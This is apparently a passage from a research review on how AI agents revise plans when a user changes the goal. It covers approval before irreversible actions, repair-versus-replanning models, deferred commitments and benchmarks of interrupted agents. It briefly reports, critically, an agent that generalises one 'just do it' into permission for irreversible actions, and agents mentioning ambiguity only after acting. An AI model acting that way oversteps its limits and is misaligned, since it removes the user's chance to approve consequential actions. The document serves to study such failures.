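### Asking before undoing

A user who moves a workshop to Marseille has not necessarily given permission to cancel the room in Lyon. Under *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a policy that allows an action under some condition also allows the agent to compensate for that action when the condition no longer holds. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), which concerns agents whose instructions change, is stricter. Giving a reason for a cancellation does not count as approving it, and each confirmation covers one exact action. If the action or its consequences change, the agent has to ask again.

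The permissive rule is reasonable when the user accepted the cancellation terms along with the booking. It works less well when the user might have another use for the item. For example, they may want the Lyon room for a different meeting, which the agent can't infer from a message about Marseille.

Waghmare and Sufi suggest basing an agent's permission to act on how reversible the action is. The agent can make an exactly restorable change and then tell the user. For a compensable action, it must ask first or stay within a budget the user has already approved. If recovery would need human help or unlimited effort, it must ask every time, and it may never take an irreversible action on its own initiative. Canonaco and colleagues similarly suggest human approval when the agent can't guarantee an acceptable limit on the cost of reversal. This rule covers cancelling the room in Lyon if another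 customer could then book it.

An agent that asked about everything would be tiresome. Waghmare and Sufi applied their policy, with no approved budget, to recordings of 1,209 ordinary runs, and it would have stopped the agent for approval 1,904 times. An impatient user may then grant too much permission. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user tells an agent to "just do it" when it asks about deleting one small file. The agent saves a note that this user prefers action over confirmation, "even for irreversible actions." An agent shouldn't treat permission to cancel a room as permission to refund 20 tickets.

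The timing of the question matters too. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests such as cancellations, where a second record also matched the user's description. In one condition, when Qwen3.5-27B took an irreversible action, it mentioned the other match in 63% of its final messages, which came after the action had gone through.

An agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, allows an agent to complete the safe parts of a task while holding back the dangerous one. The workshop agent can look for rooms in Marseille and ask the train company about exchanges. It can then ask one question that includes the refund on the room, the terms for the tickets and the deadline for each.

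The guests are harder to deal with, because any of the 20 might book a hotel in Lyon before hearing that the city has changed. Waghmare and Sufi class a message to outsiders as irreversible, so under their policy the agent needs the user's permission to email the guests. The agent should therefore ask about that email first and send it as soon as the user agrees, even if the new address has to follow later.

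## When should an agent repair, replan or abandon the task?

Deciding whether to repair a plan, replan or abandon the task takes time that the agent could spend acting. Before researchers compared repair with replanning, philosophers and computer scientists asked when an agent should reconsider its plan.

### Whether to reopen the plan

Much of this work starts from Bratman (1987), a philosophical account in which an intention is part of a partially complete plan that guides the agent's later reasoning. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned the account into a design for artificial agents. Their starting point was that thinking takes time, during which the world can change. A plan reduces the thinking an agent has to do, but only if the agent mostly sticks to it. For example, an agent that has decided to attend a meeting can stop comparing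 ways to spend the afternoon and just work out how to get there.

Their design has a *filter* that discards any option that conflicts with the current plan. Since the agent made the plan without knowing everything, the design also has an *override*, a set of conditions under which a conflicting option gets past the filter. The agent then compares that option with the plan and may still keep the plan.

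Bratman and colleagues illustrate this with Rosie, a robot that sets out to fix a faulty computer display and brings a replacement picture tube. If Rosie arrives to find that the contrast is just set wrong, reconsidering the plan is worthwhile, because adjusting the contrast takes far less work than fitting a tube. If the old tube instead turns out to be repairable, Rosie could weigh the two options at length and conclude that repair is slightly better, but lose more time deciding than the better choice saves.

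An agent is called *cautious* when it reconsiders its plan and *bold* when it continues with it. No override, the rule that triggers reconsideration, makes the right choice every time. An override strict enough to prevent wasted deliberation will also block some options worth taking.

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, compared bold and cautious agents in Tileworld, a simulated grid where holes appear and disappear and an agent scores points by filling them. Bold agents never reconsidered before reaching their current target, while cautious agents reconsidered at every clock tick. According to *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani's philosophical review of this research, bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

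A designer who doesn't know how fast the world will change can't choose between the two in advance. In 2001, Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, let the agent choose as it went along, by comparing the estimated value of deliberating with that of acting. In their version of Tileworld, the agent only had to reach a hole to score. It kept going as long as

distance to the target hole < average distance to a square on the grid ÷ estimated number of new holes since it last deliberated.

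If the average distance is 10 squares and two holes have probably appeared, the agent keeps going when its target is less than five squares away and otherwise reconsiders.

When planning took no time, this adaptive agent outscored both fixed types at every speed of change. When each new plan took four time steps, it scored about the same as the bold agent but made far fewer moves. The cautious agent suffered most from slow planning because it made a new plan after every step.

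Cariani objects that the rule leaves out obvious considerations, such as how many points each hole is worth, and that such a specific rule may fail when the task changes. He proposes that an agent should reconsider when a new option is much better in at least one respect that takes almost no effort to check. In Tileworld, that could be a hole's points or its distance.

Cariani also separates when to reconsider a plan from how to revise it, and notes that a change in what the agent wants can be a reason to reconsider. For an agent working for somebody else, a message that changes the goal should always trigger the override. Otherwise, if a workshop moved from Lyon to Marseille, the filter protecting the Lyon plan would discard every venue in Marseille because it conflicts with that plan.

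### Three payoffs

Once the agent has reopened the plan, it needs a way to compare its options. Tewari published a model for this in November 2026. He works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI, and says he may hold investments whose value the subject could affect. He supports the model with mathematical proofs and numerical checks but reports no trials on agents.

The model applies to disruptions. Its main variable is *d*, the share of the remaining plan that a disruption affects, counting both the broken steps and every later step that depends on them. The agent chooses whichever option has the highest payoff:

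- Repair: *V* − quality loss − repair cost − σ × repair distance
- Replan: *V* − replanning cost − σ × replanning distance
- Abandon: *W*

Here *V* is the value of the best plan still available, which replanning is assumed to find. Repair may produce a worse plan, so it has a quality loss. *W* is the value of giving up or handing the task to a human. The *stability price*, σ, is the penalty for each unit of plan distance. It represents the trouble that changes cause for people and agents who relied on the old plan.

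Tewari illustrates the model with these baseline figures:

| Quantity | Baseline value |
|---|---|
| Remaining steps | 30 |
| Value of the best available plan, *V* | 40 |
| Replanning cost | 3 |
| Replanning distance | 0.8 per step, or 24 in total |
| Repair cost | 6*d*^1.2 |
| Quality loss from repair | 8*d*^1.5 |
| Repair distance | 0.25*d* per step, or 7.5*d* in total |

These figures are invented to illustrate the trade-off. If the disruption affects half the plan, the work of repairing it reduces the payoff by 2.6 and the loss in quality reduces it by another 2.8, leaving 34.6 when there is no penalty for changes. Replanning is better in that case, with a payoff of 37. With a stability penalty of 0.25, changes to the plan reduce the payoff by a further 0.9 for repair and 6 for replanning, so repair is better by 33.6 to 31.

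| Share affected | Repair, σ = 0 | Replan, σ = 0 | Repair, σ = 0.25 | Replan, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38.4 | 37.0 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 50% | 34.6 | 37.0 | 33.6 | 31.0 |
| 80% | 29.7 | 37.0 | 28.2 | 31.0 |

Repair gets worse as the damage grows, while the payoff from replanning stays the same. There is therefore at most one point at which the better choice switches from repair to replanning. In the baseline case, repair is better when

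6*d*^1.2 + 8*d*^1.5 < 3 + σ × (24 − 7.5*d*).

With no stability price, the two sides are equal when *d* is about 0.32, so the agent should repair if the disruption affects up to nine of the 30 steps and otherwise replan. At a price of 0.25, the threshold rises to about 0.65, or 19 steps. Above a price of about 0.67, repair beats replanning even when the disruption affects every step, which Tewari calls *stability lock-in*.

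The model also gives the exact price at which the agent should keep a repaired plan that would otherwise lose to a fresh one:

σ* = (quality loss + repair cost − replanning cost) ÷ (replanning distance − repair distance).

When the disruption affects half the baseline plan, this ratio is 2.44 ÷ 20.25, or about 0.12. Whoever sets the penalty per change can therefore check whether they would accept a plan worth 2.8 less to avoid about 20 changes.

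Abandoning the task becomes relevant when *W*, the value of handing it to a human, is high. If *W* is 30, replanning is no longer worthwhile above a price of about 0.29. At a price of 0.4, the agent should repair the plan when the disruption affects up to about 66% of it, and abandon the task beyond that. This result is strange if the price stands for other people's reliance on the plan, because abandoning the task may let them down too. The model leaves out this harm, so whoever sets *W* has to subtract it.

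### Cheap planning and the cost of approval

Language models can write a new plan quickly and cheaply. Tewari proves that, as the cost of replanning falls to zero, an agent with no stability price will replan after every disruption, provided that a fresh plan is better than abandoning the task. When replanning is free, the only reason to keep a worse plan is that somebody relies on it. With a stability price of 0.25, for example, the baseline agent would still repair the plan if the disruption affected less than about 48% of it, even though replanning was free.

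This depends on repair still taking some effort. A language model may be able to fix a small fault with almost no effort and no loss of quality, and Tewari notes that an agent should then repair minor damage even if replanning takes no effort. Another assumption is that a fresh plan is the best one available. In an extension, replanning can fail, which makes repair more attractive if the planner is unreliable.

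The approval process also affects the choice. Suppose a manager has to review any revised plan, and the review takes an hour however much has changed. Repair and replanning both require that hour, so it gives no reason to prefer either, but it does make carrying on with the current plan or abandoning the task more attractive. Review time favours repair over replanning only if it grows with the number of changes.

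Tewari tested the basic results on 3,946 randomly generated cases, with about 1.6 million evaluations, and found no violations. This is good evidence that the algebra is right, but it can't show that real agents have costs like these. Some outside evidence supports the assumption that repair changes less than replanning. In one delivery domain that Fox and colleagues tested, repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the original plan's first step, while replanning changed 66.0%.

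### Repeated disruptions

A plan may need revising several times. In Tewari's extended model, each disruption adds to the mismatch between the plan and the world. The plan still works, but the mismatch causes a loss in every period until the agent revises the plan. Revising also causes a loss, so the agent should tolerate a small mismatch.

A version with two periods shows how much. Suppose a revision costs κ, the mismatch costs θ per period, and there is a probability *p* that another disruption will occur before the second period. The agent should carry on if

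θ ≤ κ ÷ (2 − *p*).

If a revision costs 3 and no further disruption is possible, the agent should tolerate a mismatch that costs up to 1.5 per period. If there is a 50% chance of another disruption, the limit rises to 2, because a revised plan might soon need revising again. Over longer time spans, Tewari found the same effect in 22 of 25 random cases but didn't prove it.

In Tileworld, by contrast, agents did better by reconsidering more often when the world changed faster, because a closer hole could appear and the agent would miss it unless it looked. In Tewari's model, change only makes the current plan worse. A user who keeps changing their mind creates both situations. The agent should read every message, because any of them may change what it should do next, but it can wait until the user settles on a plan before paying for another venue booking that it can't cancel.

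Repairs can also make a plan harder to work with. Tewari calls this *patch debt* and measures it by the number of repairs since the last fresh plan. Suppose a plan has ten periods left, each repair adds 0.1 to the cost of every period, and a fresh plan costs 3.5 more than another repair. If no more disruptions are likely, the agent should make a third repair, because the total debt of 3 is still below 3.5. A fourth would raise the debt to 4, so the agent should replan.

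In the full model, the best policy also switches from repair to replanning once the debt is large enough, provided the debt can grow beyond the extra cost of a fresh plan. If the debt levels off below that cost, repairing forever can be the best policy. The model assumes that every repair adds to the debt, but Tewari acknowledges that a repair that tidies up the plan could reduce it.

### When to measure the damage

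The agent may know that something has gone wrong without knowing how much of the plan it affects. It can find out by checking each step against the new situation, but this takes time, so it is worth doing only if the result could change the agent's decision.

Suppose the baseline agent estimates that a disruption is equally likely to affect 20% or 80% of its plan, and there is no stability penalty. If it doesn't check which case it faces, it does best by replanning, with a payoff of 37. If it checks first, it can repair the plan in the mild case for 38.4 and replan in the severe case for 37, an average of 37.7. Checking therefore raises the expected payoff by 0.7, and the agent should skip it if the effort of checking lowers the payoff by more than that.

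At a stability price of 0.25, the same check is worth twice as much. Without checking, the agent now does best by repairing, which averages 33.1. Checking first raises the average to 34.5 because the agent avoids a bad repair in the severe case.

Tewari points out that the common rule "always replan" is right when every likely disruption is severe and replanning is better than abandoning the task. The agent can then replan without checking the damage first. Greater uncertainty about the damage doesn't necessarily make a check more useful. For example, an agent that would replan after any damage above 32% doesn't need to know whether the damage is 60% or 90%.

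### Repair and replanning on disrupted trips

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three approaches on travel plans disrupted by a cancelled flight, an unavailable hotel or a closed attraction. The study used 500 cases with a single disruption and 200 with two or three at once. In 125 of the single-disruption cases, a hotel the traveller required was unavailable, so the right answer was that no valid trip existed.

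For full replanning, a language model extracted the traveller's requirements and the constraint solver Z3 searched for a new trip that met them. For hierarchical repair, Yuan and colleagues used IPyHOPPER, which replaces failed branches of a task tree. For local editing, a language model added, replaced or deleted individual items in the old itinerary.

These results are with Gemini 3.8 Flash, except for IPyHOPPER, which doesn't use a language model. The figures for edits and preservation cover only successful revisions of trips that were still possible.

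| Disruptions | Method | Success | Average edits | Itinerary preserved | Average tokens | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | Full replanning | 97.0% | 6.6 | 65% | 1,369 | 3.9 s |
| Single | Hierarchical repair | 96.8% | 1.0 | 93% | 0 | 2.0 s |
| Single | Local editing | 87.8% | 1.0 | 93% | 23,469 | 13.0 s |
| Compound | Full replanning | 93.0% | 9.1 | 57% | 1,594 | 4.5 s |
| Compound | Hierarchical repair | 89.0% | 2.2 | 87% | 0 | 2.3 s |
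| Compound | Local editing | 67.0% | 2.1 | 86% | 67,631 | 30.8 s |

On single disruptions, full replanning succeeded in 485 cases and hierarchical repair in 484, but replanning changed far more of the trip. On the 346 trips that both methods revised successfully, replanning preserved 65% of the itinerary and repair preserved 93%, so the gap isn't due to the methods succeeding on different cases.

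Hierarchical repair usually took about two seconds, but on 12 of the 200 compound cases it reached the five-minute limit without an answer, which raised its average time to 20 seconds. Local editing did worst when a flight, a hotel and an attraction all became unavailable, succeeding on 19 of 50 cases, compared with 41 for hierarchical repair and 46 for replanning.

The results also depended on the language model. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, local editing beat replanning by 88.6% to 84.6% on single disruptions. Replanning revised more of the possible trips, but it recognised only 68% of the impossible ones, while local editing recognised them all.

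An agent can use these results to choose between repair and replanning by assigning a price to each edit, called a stability price. On compound disruptions, replanning succeeded four percentage points more often than hierarchical repair but made about 6.4 more edits per case, counting failures as no edits. If a failed revision is worth nothing and computing costs are negligible, replanning is better only when each edit costs less than about 0.6% of the trip's value, or about 12 euros for a trip worth 2,000 euros. Even this threshold may be too high, because a lead of eight cases in 200 could be due to chance.

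Tewari cites the study as consistent with the model because replanning outperformed repair when the damage was greater and the planner was strong. But he placed the results on his chart by judgement and did not fit the model to them.

Yuan and colleagues caution that the methods also differed in the feedback they received, the options they could consider and their computing budgets, so the results can't isolate the effect of repairing rather than replanning. The disruptions were synthetic, and the compound groups used different itineraries that the researchers had not matched for difficulty. The replanner also wasn't instructed to stay close to the old trip. It might have preserved more of that trip if it had preferred the original flights and hotels among equally good options.

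The traveller's request never changed in the study, which is its most important limitation for an agent whose user has changed their mind. Keeping 93% of an itinerary is clearly good when the traveller still wants the same trip, but it is probably wrong if they now want to visit another city. None of the trips had started either, so the study didn't measure what it takes to undo completed steps.

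### Adapting the model to a changed goal

Tewari's model doesn't cover goal changes, but it can be adapted. In the original model, an undamaged plan keeps its full value because the user still wants the same thing. After a goal change, an undamaged plan may be worth very little. The agent should therefore value every option, including carrying on, by the new goal.

The affected share of the plan is also a poor guide. In the workshop plan, the move to Marseille affects three of the four remaining steps, so *d* is 0.75, but this doesn't count the five steps the agent has to add. If a user adds a requirement, every old step may still be useful, and *d* would then be zero even if the new requirement meant weeks of work. It is better to draft both a repaired plan and a fresh one and estimate the cost of each directly, including the cost of undoing completed steps, which may differ between the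 two.

Tewari's threshold also relies on repair never changing more of the plan than replanning does. In the workshop example, the repaired plan differs more from the old plan than the replanned one, which uses the all-in-one hotel, does.

The stability penalty causes the most serious problem. Suppose someone set it at 4 per unit of plan distance while the workshop was still planned for Lyon. The user now values a workshop in Lyon at 20 and one in Marseille at 40, or 44 if it uses the hotel, which is cheaper. These invented values already include any money lost or recovered on the old bookings.

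| Option | Value | Planning cost | Plan distance | Payoff at the old price | Payoff with no price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on in Lyon | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Edited Marseille plan | 40 | 1 | 7 | 11 | 39 |
| Marseille hotel plan | 44 | 3 | 6 | 17 | 41 |

With the old penalty for changing the plan, the agent would hold the workshop in Lyon, even though it had understood the message and correctly estimated that the user wanted Marseille twice as much. The penalty applies to the changes the user has asked for.

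A smaller penalty for changing the plan can also lead to the wrong kind of revision. If a goal change affects half of the baseline plan, a penalty of 0.25 shifts the choice from replanning to repair. The user would then get a worse plan in order to limit changes they may not mind.

To reset the penalty for changing the plan, the agent should stop counting changes that the user requested and anything that necessarily follows from them. Measuring distance from a version of the old plan updated for Marseille only partly achieves this. If that version were the edited plan, the agent would still penalize the hotel plan for five differences from a plan that nobody has seen or relied on.

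Penalizing broken commitments instead, as in the warehouse experiment, avoids this. Suppose changing the hours announced in the invitations would inconvenience the guests enough to lower a plan's payoff by 5. If the hotel is free at those hours, the hotel plan keeps its payoff of 41 and beats the edited plan's 39. If the hotel is free only in the evening, the hotel plan's payoff falls to 36 and the edited plan is better.

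Sometimes commitments to other people are so costly to break that continuing the old plan still has the highest payoff. All 20 guests might have paid for hotels in Lyon that they can't cancel, for example. The agent should then explain this to the user and ask whether they still want to move the workshop. It shouldn't quietly finish the old plan, because the user may know of a way to compensate the guests or have a reason for moving that outweighs their losses.

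After a goal change, measuring the damage to the old plan also helps the agent find commitments it needs to undo. If the user cancels the workshop and asks for a grant application instead, the agent can plan the application without looking at the workshop steps, but it still needs to look for bookings to cancel. Tewari's model doesn't account for this, since it gives an agent that is certain to replan no reason to examine the old plan.

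## How can an agent plan so that a later change costs less?

By the time the user moved the workshop to Marseille, the agent had paid 1,800 euros for Lyon and told 20 people to go there. No repair or replanning method could have undone all of that. An agent that expects its goal to change can reduce the loss by leaving some decisions open and putting off purchases it can't fully undo.

### Leaving parts of the plan open

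Real projects often start without settled goals. Smith's *Planning as an Iterative Process* describes planning for NASA's Mars rovers as part of a process that begins before anyone has fully decided what the mission should achieve.

In *continual planning*, the agent starts to act before its plan is complete. *A Survey of Research in Distributed, Continual Planning* (desJardins, Durfee and colleagues, 1999) describes such an agent as interleaving planning with execution, taking account of what it doesn't know, and replanning when the situation changes or an action fails. The agent must still decide which parts of the plan to put off, and how to work towards its goal without them. *Continual planning and acting in dynamic multiagent environments* (Brenner and Nebel, 2009) proposes a method for doing both.

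One example is a robot that has to visit every room in an apartment and has a map but doesn't know which doors are open. Ten doors have 1,024 possible combinations of open and closed, and a plan that covers them all could become enormous. If the robot instead enters the next room and looks around before planning further, it has to plan only for the doors as it finds them.

Their method uses placeholder steps called *assertions*. A placeholder has preconditions and effects, so the planner can use it like any other step, but the agent can never carry it out. At least one of its preconditions is a *replanning condition*, typically that the agent knows a certain fact. The placeholder stands in for a part of the plan that the agent can't work out until that condition holds. The whole plan then counts as invalid, and the agent has to replace the placeholder with real steps.

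The planner also has to include a way to meet the replanning condition, so that the agent gets the missing information. The planner can't use a placeholder to put off a decision it already has enough information to make.

In one of Brenner and Nebel's simulations, a household robot called MrChips asks another agent, MrData, what it can do. MrData wants coffee, and MrChips adopts this as a new goal. It doesn't know where the coffee is, so it makes this plan:

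1. Ask MrData where the coffee is.
2. Wait for MrData to answer.
3. Fetch the coffee. (This is a placeholder, with the replanning condition that MrChips knows where the coffee is.)
4. Give MrData the coffee.

MrData answers that the coffee is in the kitchen. This meets the replanning condition, so MrChips plans again. It can't open the kitchen door, so it asks MrData to open it, then goes in and fetches the coffee. Until MrData answered, MrChips could not have known that it would need a door opened.

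### Placeholders when the goal changes

The workshop agent could use placeholders for lunch and the projector, and make the user's confirmation of the venue the condition for replanning. The plan would then include a step for asking the user to confirm the venue. If the user replies that the workshop should be in Marseille, "arrange lunch at the venue" still belongs in the plan.

The edited plan in the earlier comparison had a plan distance of seven. With these placeholders the distance would be three, because the agent would only have to add a new booking, the ticket exchange and an email to the guests. Part of this improvement comes from how plan distance counts steps, since the agent still has to find a caterer in Marseille. But the placeholders also have a real benefit, because nobody has seen a Lyon caterer's name in the plan and made arrangements around it.

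Brenner and Nebel's agent repeatedly checks whether its plan would still achieve the current goal, so it detects a changed goal without waiting for a step to fail. However, it then removes only the steps it can no longer carry out and adds new ones after the rest. A lunch order planned for Lyon would therefore stay in the plan even if the new goal made it unnecessary. Brenner and Nebel also allow replanning from scratch when stability doesn't matter, which avoids this problem.

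The basic version of their method also rejects any request that conflicts with the agent's existing goals. That is reasonable when requests come from several agents of equal standing. An agent working for one user needs a different rule, under which a new request such as "in Marseille" replaces the earlier "in Lyon."

Brenner and Nebel tested continual planning on grids where several agents had to reach their own target squares without colliding. On a 10 × 10 grid, agents that could see five squares away succeeded in 99% of cases if they forgot each observation after five rounds, and in 90% if they never forgot. Agents that could see the whole grid succeeded every time because Brenner and Nebel had excluded the layouts where those agents failed. Forgetting helped because it made the agents look again instead of relying on outdated observations. Similarly, an agent that has put off buying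 train tickets should check the price again before it decides. The agents' targets never changed, so the test doesn't measure how well placeholders work when a goal changes.

Placeholders also carry a risk, because each one relies on its designer's belief that the agent can fill in the details later. Brenner and Nebel warn that an agent which postpones problems may run into a dead end. For example, an agent might pay a deposit on a room and then learn that the venue doesn't allow outside caterers. It can leave the choice of caterer open, but it should check the venue's rules before paying.

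### How damage spreads through a plan

The damage from a change also depends on how the steps are connected. Tewari calculated how many steps an agent has to recheck, on average, when one randomly chosen step breaks. In a plan with *n* steps, the average is

1 + *R*/*n*,

where *R* is the number of ordered pairs of steps in which the second depends on the first, directly or through other steps. The 1 is the broken step itself, and *R*/*n* is the average number of steps that depend on it.

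In a single chain of 12 steps, 11 steps depend on the first, 10 on the second, and so on down to none on the last. That makes 66 pairs, so *R* is 66 and the average is 1 + 66/12 = 6.5. If the same 12 steps form four separate chains of three, each chain has only three pairs, so *R* is 12 and the average is 1 + 12/12 = 2.

| Arrangement of 12 steps | Dependent pairs, *R* | Average number of steps to recheck |
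|---|---|---|
| One chain of 12 | 66 | 6.5 |
| Two chains of six | 30 | 3.5 |
| Four chains of three | 12 | 2 |
| No dependencies | 0 | 1 |

A plan made of separate chains can therefore lose more steps before it reaches Tewari's threshold for replanning. An agent can calculate the average before execution, and Tewari suggests rewarding planners for keeping it low.

The formula is exact for one broken step. When several steps break, some later steps may depend on more than one of them, so adding up the separate figures can count the same step twice. The result is also an upper limit on the real damage. For example, if one hire firm cancels but another can deliver the same projector, the steps that need a projector are unaffected.

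But a goal change affects every step that relied on the old requirement, not steps chosen at random. If each of the four short chains starts with a step that assumes the workshop is in Lyon, changing the city affects all 12 steps instead of two. In the single chain, a change that concerns only the last step affects one step instead of six or seven.

The workshop plan shows how many more steps a goal change can affect than a random failure. Suppose the venue comparison leads to the booking, and the booking supplies the address for the invitations, lunch, projector and schedule. Lunch and the badges depend on the guest list, and the schedule depends on the draft agenda. Counting indirect dependencies, that makes 12 dependent pairs among ten steps, so a random failure affects 2.2 steps on average, including the one that fails. The move to Marseille affects seven: the venue comparison, the booking,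 the train tickets and the four steps that need the address.

To prepare for goal changes, the agent should instead identify which steps depend on each requirement the user might change. Separate chains of steps still help, because the agent can choose which chain to work on first.

### Buying the tickets last

The agent can use that freedom to start with steps that would be useful in any city and postpone those that are expensive or impossible to undo. Here is the workshop plan in a new order, with the money lost if the user changes the city right after each step and the agent claims every available refund.

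| Step | Relies on the city? | Money lost if the city changes now |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect names and diets | No | None |
| 2. Draft the agenda | No | None |
| 3. Ask the guests to keep the day free | No | None |
| 4. Print badges | No | None |
| 5. Compare venues | Yes | None |
| 6. Book a venue | Yes | 150 euros |
| 7. Order catering | Yes | 150 euros, plus any cancellation fees |
| 8. Arrange a projector | Yes | 150 euros, plus any cancellation fees |
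| 9. Write the schedule and send it with the address | Yes | 150 euros, plus any cancellation fees |
| 10. Buy train tickets | Yes | 750 euros, plus any cancellation fees |

If the user's message again comes after six steps, the agent loses 150 euros instead of 750.

The new order also splits the invitation into two messages. Guests need the date early so they can keep it free, but they don't need the address yet. If the first message gives only the date, it will still be correct after a change of city.

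The venue booking can't wait until the end, because three later steps need the address. When an agent has to make a commitment early, it can look for terms that make cancelling easier, such as a free provisional booking or a later cancellation deadline.

### What waiting costs

Tickets may become more expensive while the agent waits. Let *p* be the probability that the user changes the city during the wait, and let *r* be the total price increase in euros. If the agent buys early and the city changes, it loses the 600 euros that the train company won't refund. If it waits and the city stays the same, it pays *r* more. If the city does change, the agent has to buy Marseille tickets at the later price in either case. Waiting is therefore cheaper on average when

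600*p* > *r*(1 − *p*), or *p* > *r*/(600 + *r*).

If waiting would add 120 euros to the price of the 20 tickets, the agent should wait if the chance of a change is more than about 17%. If waiting would add 300 euros, the chance has to be more than 33%. Buying early becomes more attractive if the agent can exchange Lyon tickets on better terms than a refund.

Suppose there is also a 5% chance that the train sells out and the agent has to hire a coach for 2,000 euros more than the early tickets. Counting this risk and the 120-euro price rise, waiting costs an average of 214 euros more if the city stays the same, and the break-even probability rises to about 26%. At that probability, buying early and waiting each have an expected cost of about 158 euros. A fully refundable fare costing 5 euros more per ticket, or 100 euros in total, would be better than either.

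An agent will rarely know *p* precisely, but it can ask the user whether Lyon is final. If the answer lowers the agent's estimate from 25% to 5%, and the only cost of waiting is the 120-euro price rise, it should buy the tickets now. Showing the user a draft plan at the same time may prompt any change of mind before the agent buys the tickets.

Waiting can also slow the work. *Continual on-line planning as decision-theoretic incremental heuristic search* (Lemons, Benton and colleagues, 2010) studies agents that receive new goals at random while acting, where the value of meeting a goal depends on when the agent meets it. An agent that held back every action in case another goal arrived would lose some of that value. The workshop agent can do the first five steps while it waits for the user to confirm the city, since comparing venues takes little effort. After that, it can't make progress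 without risking money, so any further wait delays the whole job. It should set a date by which it will book the venue, and tell the user that date in advance.

Waiting may also inconvenience the guests. People who learn the address and train times a week before the workshop have less time to arrange childcare or book a hotel. An agent that considers only the user's 600 euros at risk will tend to wait too long.

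## How well do language-model agents adapt when the user changes the task?

In most tests from 2025 and 2026, language-model agents did worse when the request changed partway through than when they had the final request from the start. Depending on the task and the kind of change, the success rate fell by anywhere from almost nothing to all the way to zero. Most of these tests grade only the result, so they show whether agents adapt but not whether they repair the old plan or replan from scratch.

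### Interrupting an agent on the web

Zou and colleagues built a test called InterruptBench from 165 existing tasks on five websites, including an online shop, a map and a forum. The original task is what the user finally wants, and a language model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote a flawed first request for it and a later message that fixes the request. The later message supplies something the first request left out (an addition), corrects a mistake (a revision) or removes an unnecessary restriction (a retraction).

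The agent first carries out the flawed request to the end. Zou and colleagues then replay the first 60% of its actions, insert the user's message and let the agent continue. The table gives the share of tasks each model completed. The figures in brackets are for runs without the message, judged against the user's final goal.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
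| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

Each model did about equally well on all three kinds of change. The message made the most difference for revisions, because an agent that carries on with a mistaken request almost always gets the wrong answer. It made the least difference for retractions, where an agent that never saw the message was often right anyway.

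The test has no scores for agents that had the correct request from the start. Opus 4.5 failed nearly half the tasks, but some may have been too hard for it even without an interruption.

InterruptBench also barely tests whether agents can undo earlier actions, since its messages don't invalidate the work already done. In the Randyland case, for example, the agent only had to replace the starting point in the map's form and recalculate the route. An agent could do well on such tasks and still fail to cancel a room in Lyon that the user no longer needs.

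### Six changes in one conversation

Tack and colleagues compared changing requests with fixed ones. They took existing tasks with automatic checks and used GPT 5.1 to separate what each task asks for from its details. The model then worked backwards from the final request. It invented wrong details for the user to correct, and earlier tasks that could have led to the final one. Each conversation contains two additions, two revisions and two switches. In one database task, the user first asks for a list of customers and later asks only for the number of customers. The user separately specifies that the customers must be women, born before 1950 and in the district of Sokolov.

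The original check grades only the final answer. The table shows the percentage accuracy of six of the nine models, first with the full request in a single message and then with six changes.

| Model | Mathematics | Databases | Search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
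| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |

The mathematics tasks are school word problems that these models almost always solve when given the whole problem at once, but GPT 5.5 failed about a fifth of them after six changes. The software tasks involve fixing real bugs in published programs. GPT 5.5's success rate on these fell much less, from 86% to 80%. There were only 50 software tasks, so the drop is a difference of three tasks and could be chance.

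Tack and colleagues report that several agents, including GPT 5.1, used up the 100 tool calls allowed after each message, so the zeros don't show that agents stuck to an old request. Fewer than 4% of calls were for editing or running code, and the rest were for searching and reading files. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 also tended to hit the limit, so Tack and colleagues gave them 200 calls. DeepSeek's unchanged 76% is therefore not comparable with GPT 5.1's zero.

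### Which changes cause trouble

Tack and colleagues also tested each kind of change separately. These are the results for GPT 5.5, in per cent.

| Changes in the conversation | Mathematics | Databases | Search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Two additions | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Two revisions | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Two switches | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All six | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

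Tack and colleagues describe switches as consistently the hardest changes, but this holds only for mathematics and databases. In search, additions hurt performance far more, perhaps because the agent had to start looking with too few clues. Revisions had little effect on performance in any of the three areas.

Longer conversations do not explain the drop in accuracy. GPT 5.1 solved 87% of the mathematics problems after three changes in four messages. When Tack and colleagues added three messages that only repeated earlier ones, it solved 87.5%. With six changes in seven messages, it solved 82%.

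Agents struggle partly because they lose track of the request. After each message, Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time in conversations with two additions and 96% with two revisions, but only 82% with two switches. Models also did worse when more changes followed a switch, because they had to combine details from before and after the switch.

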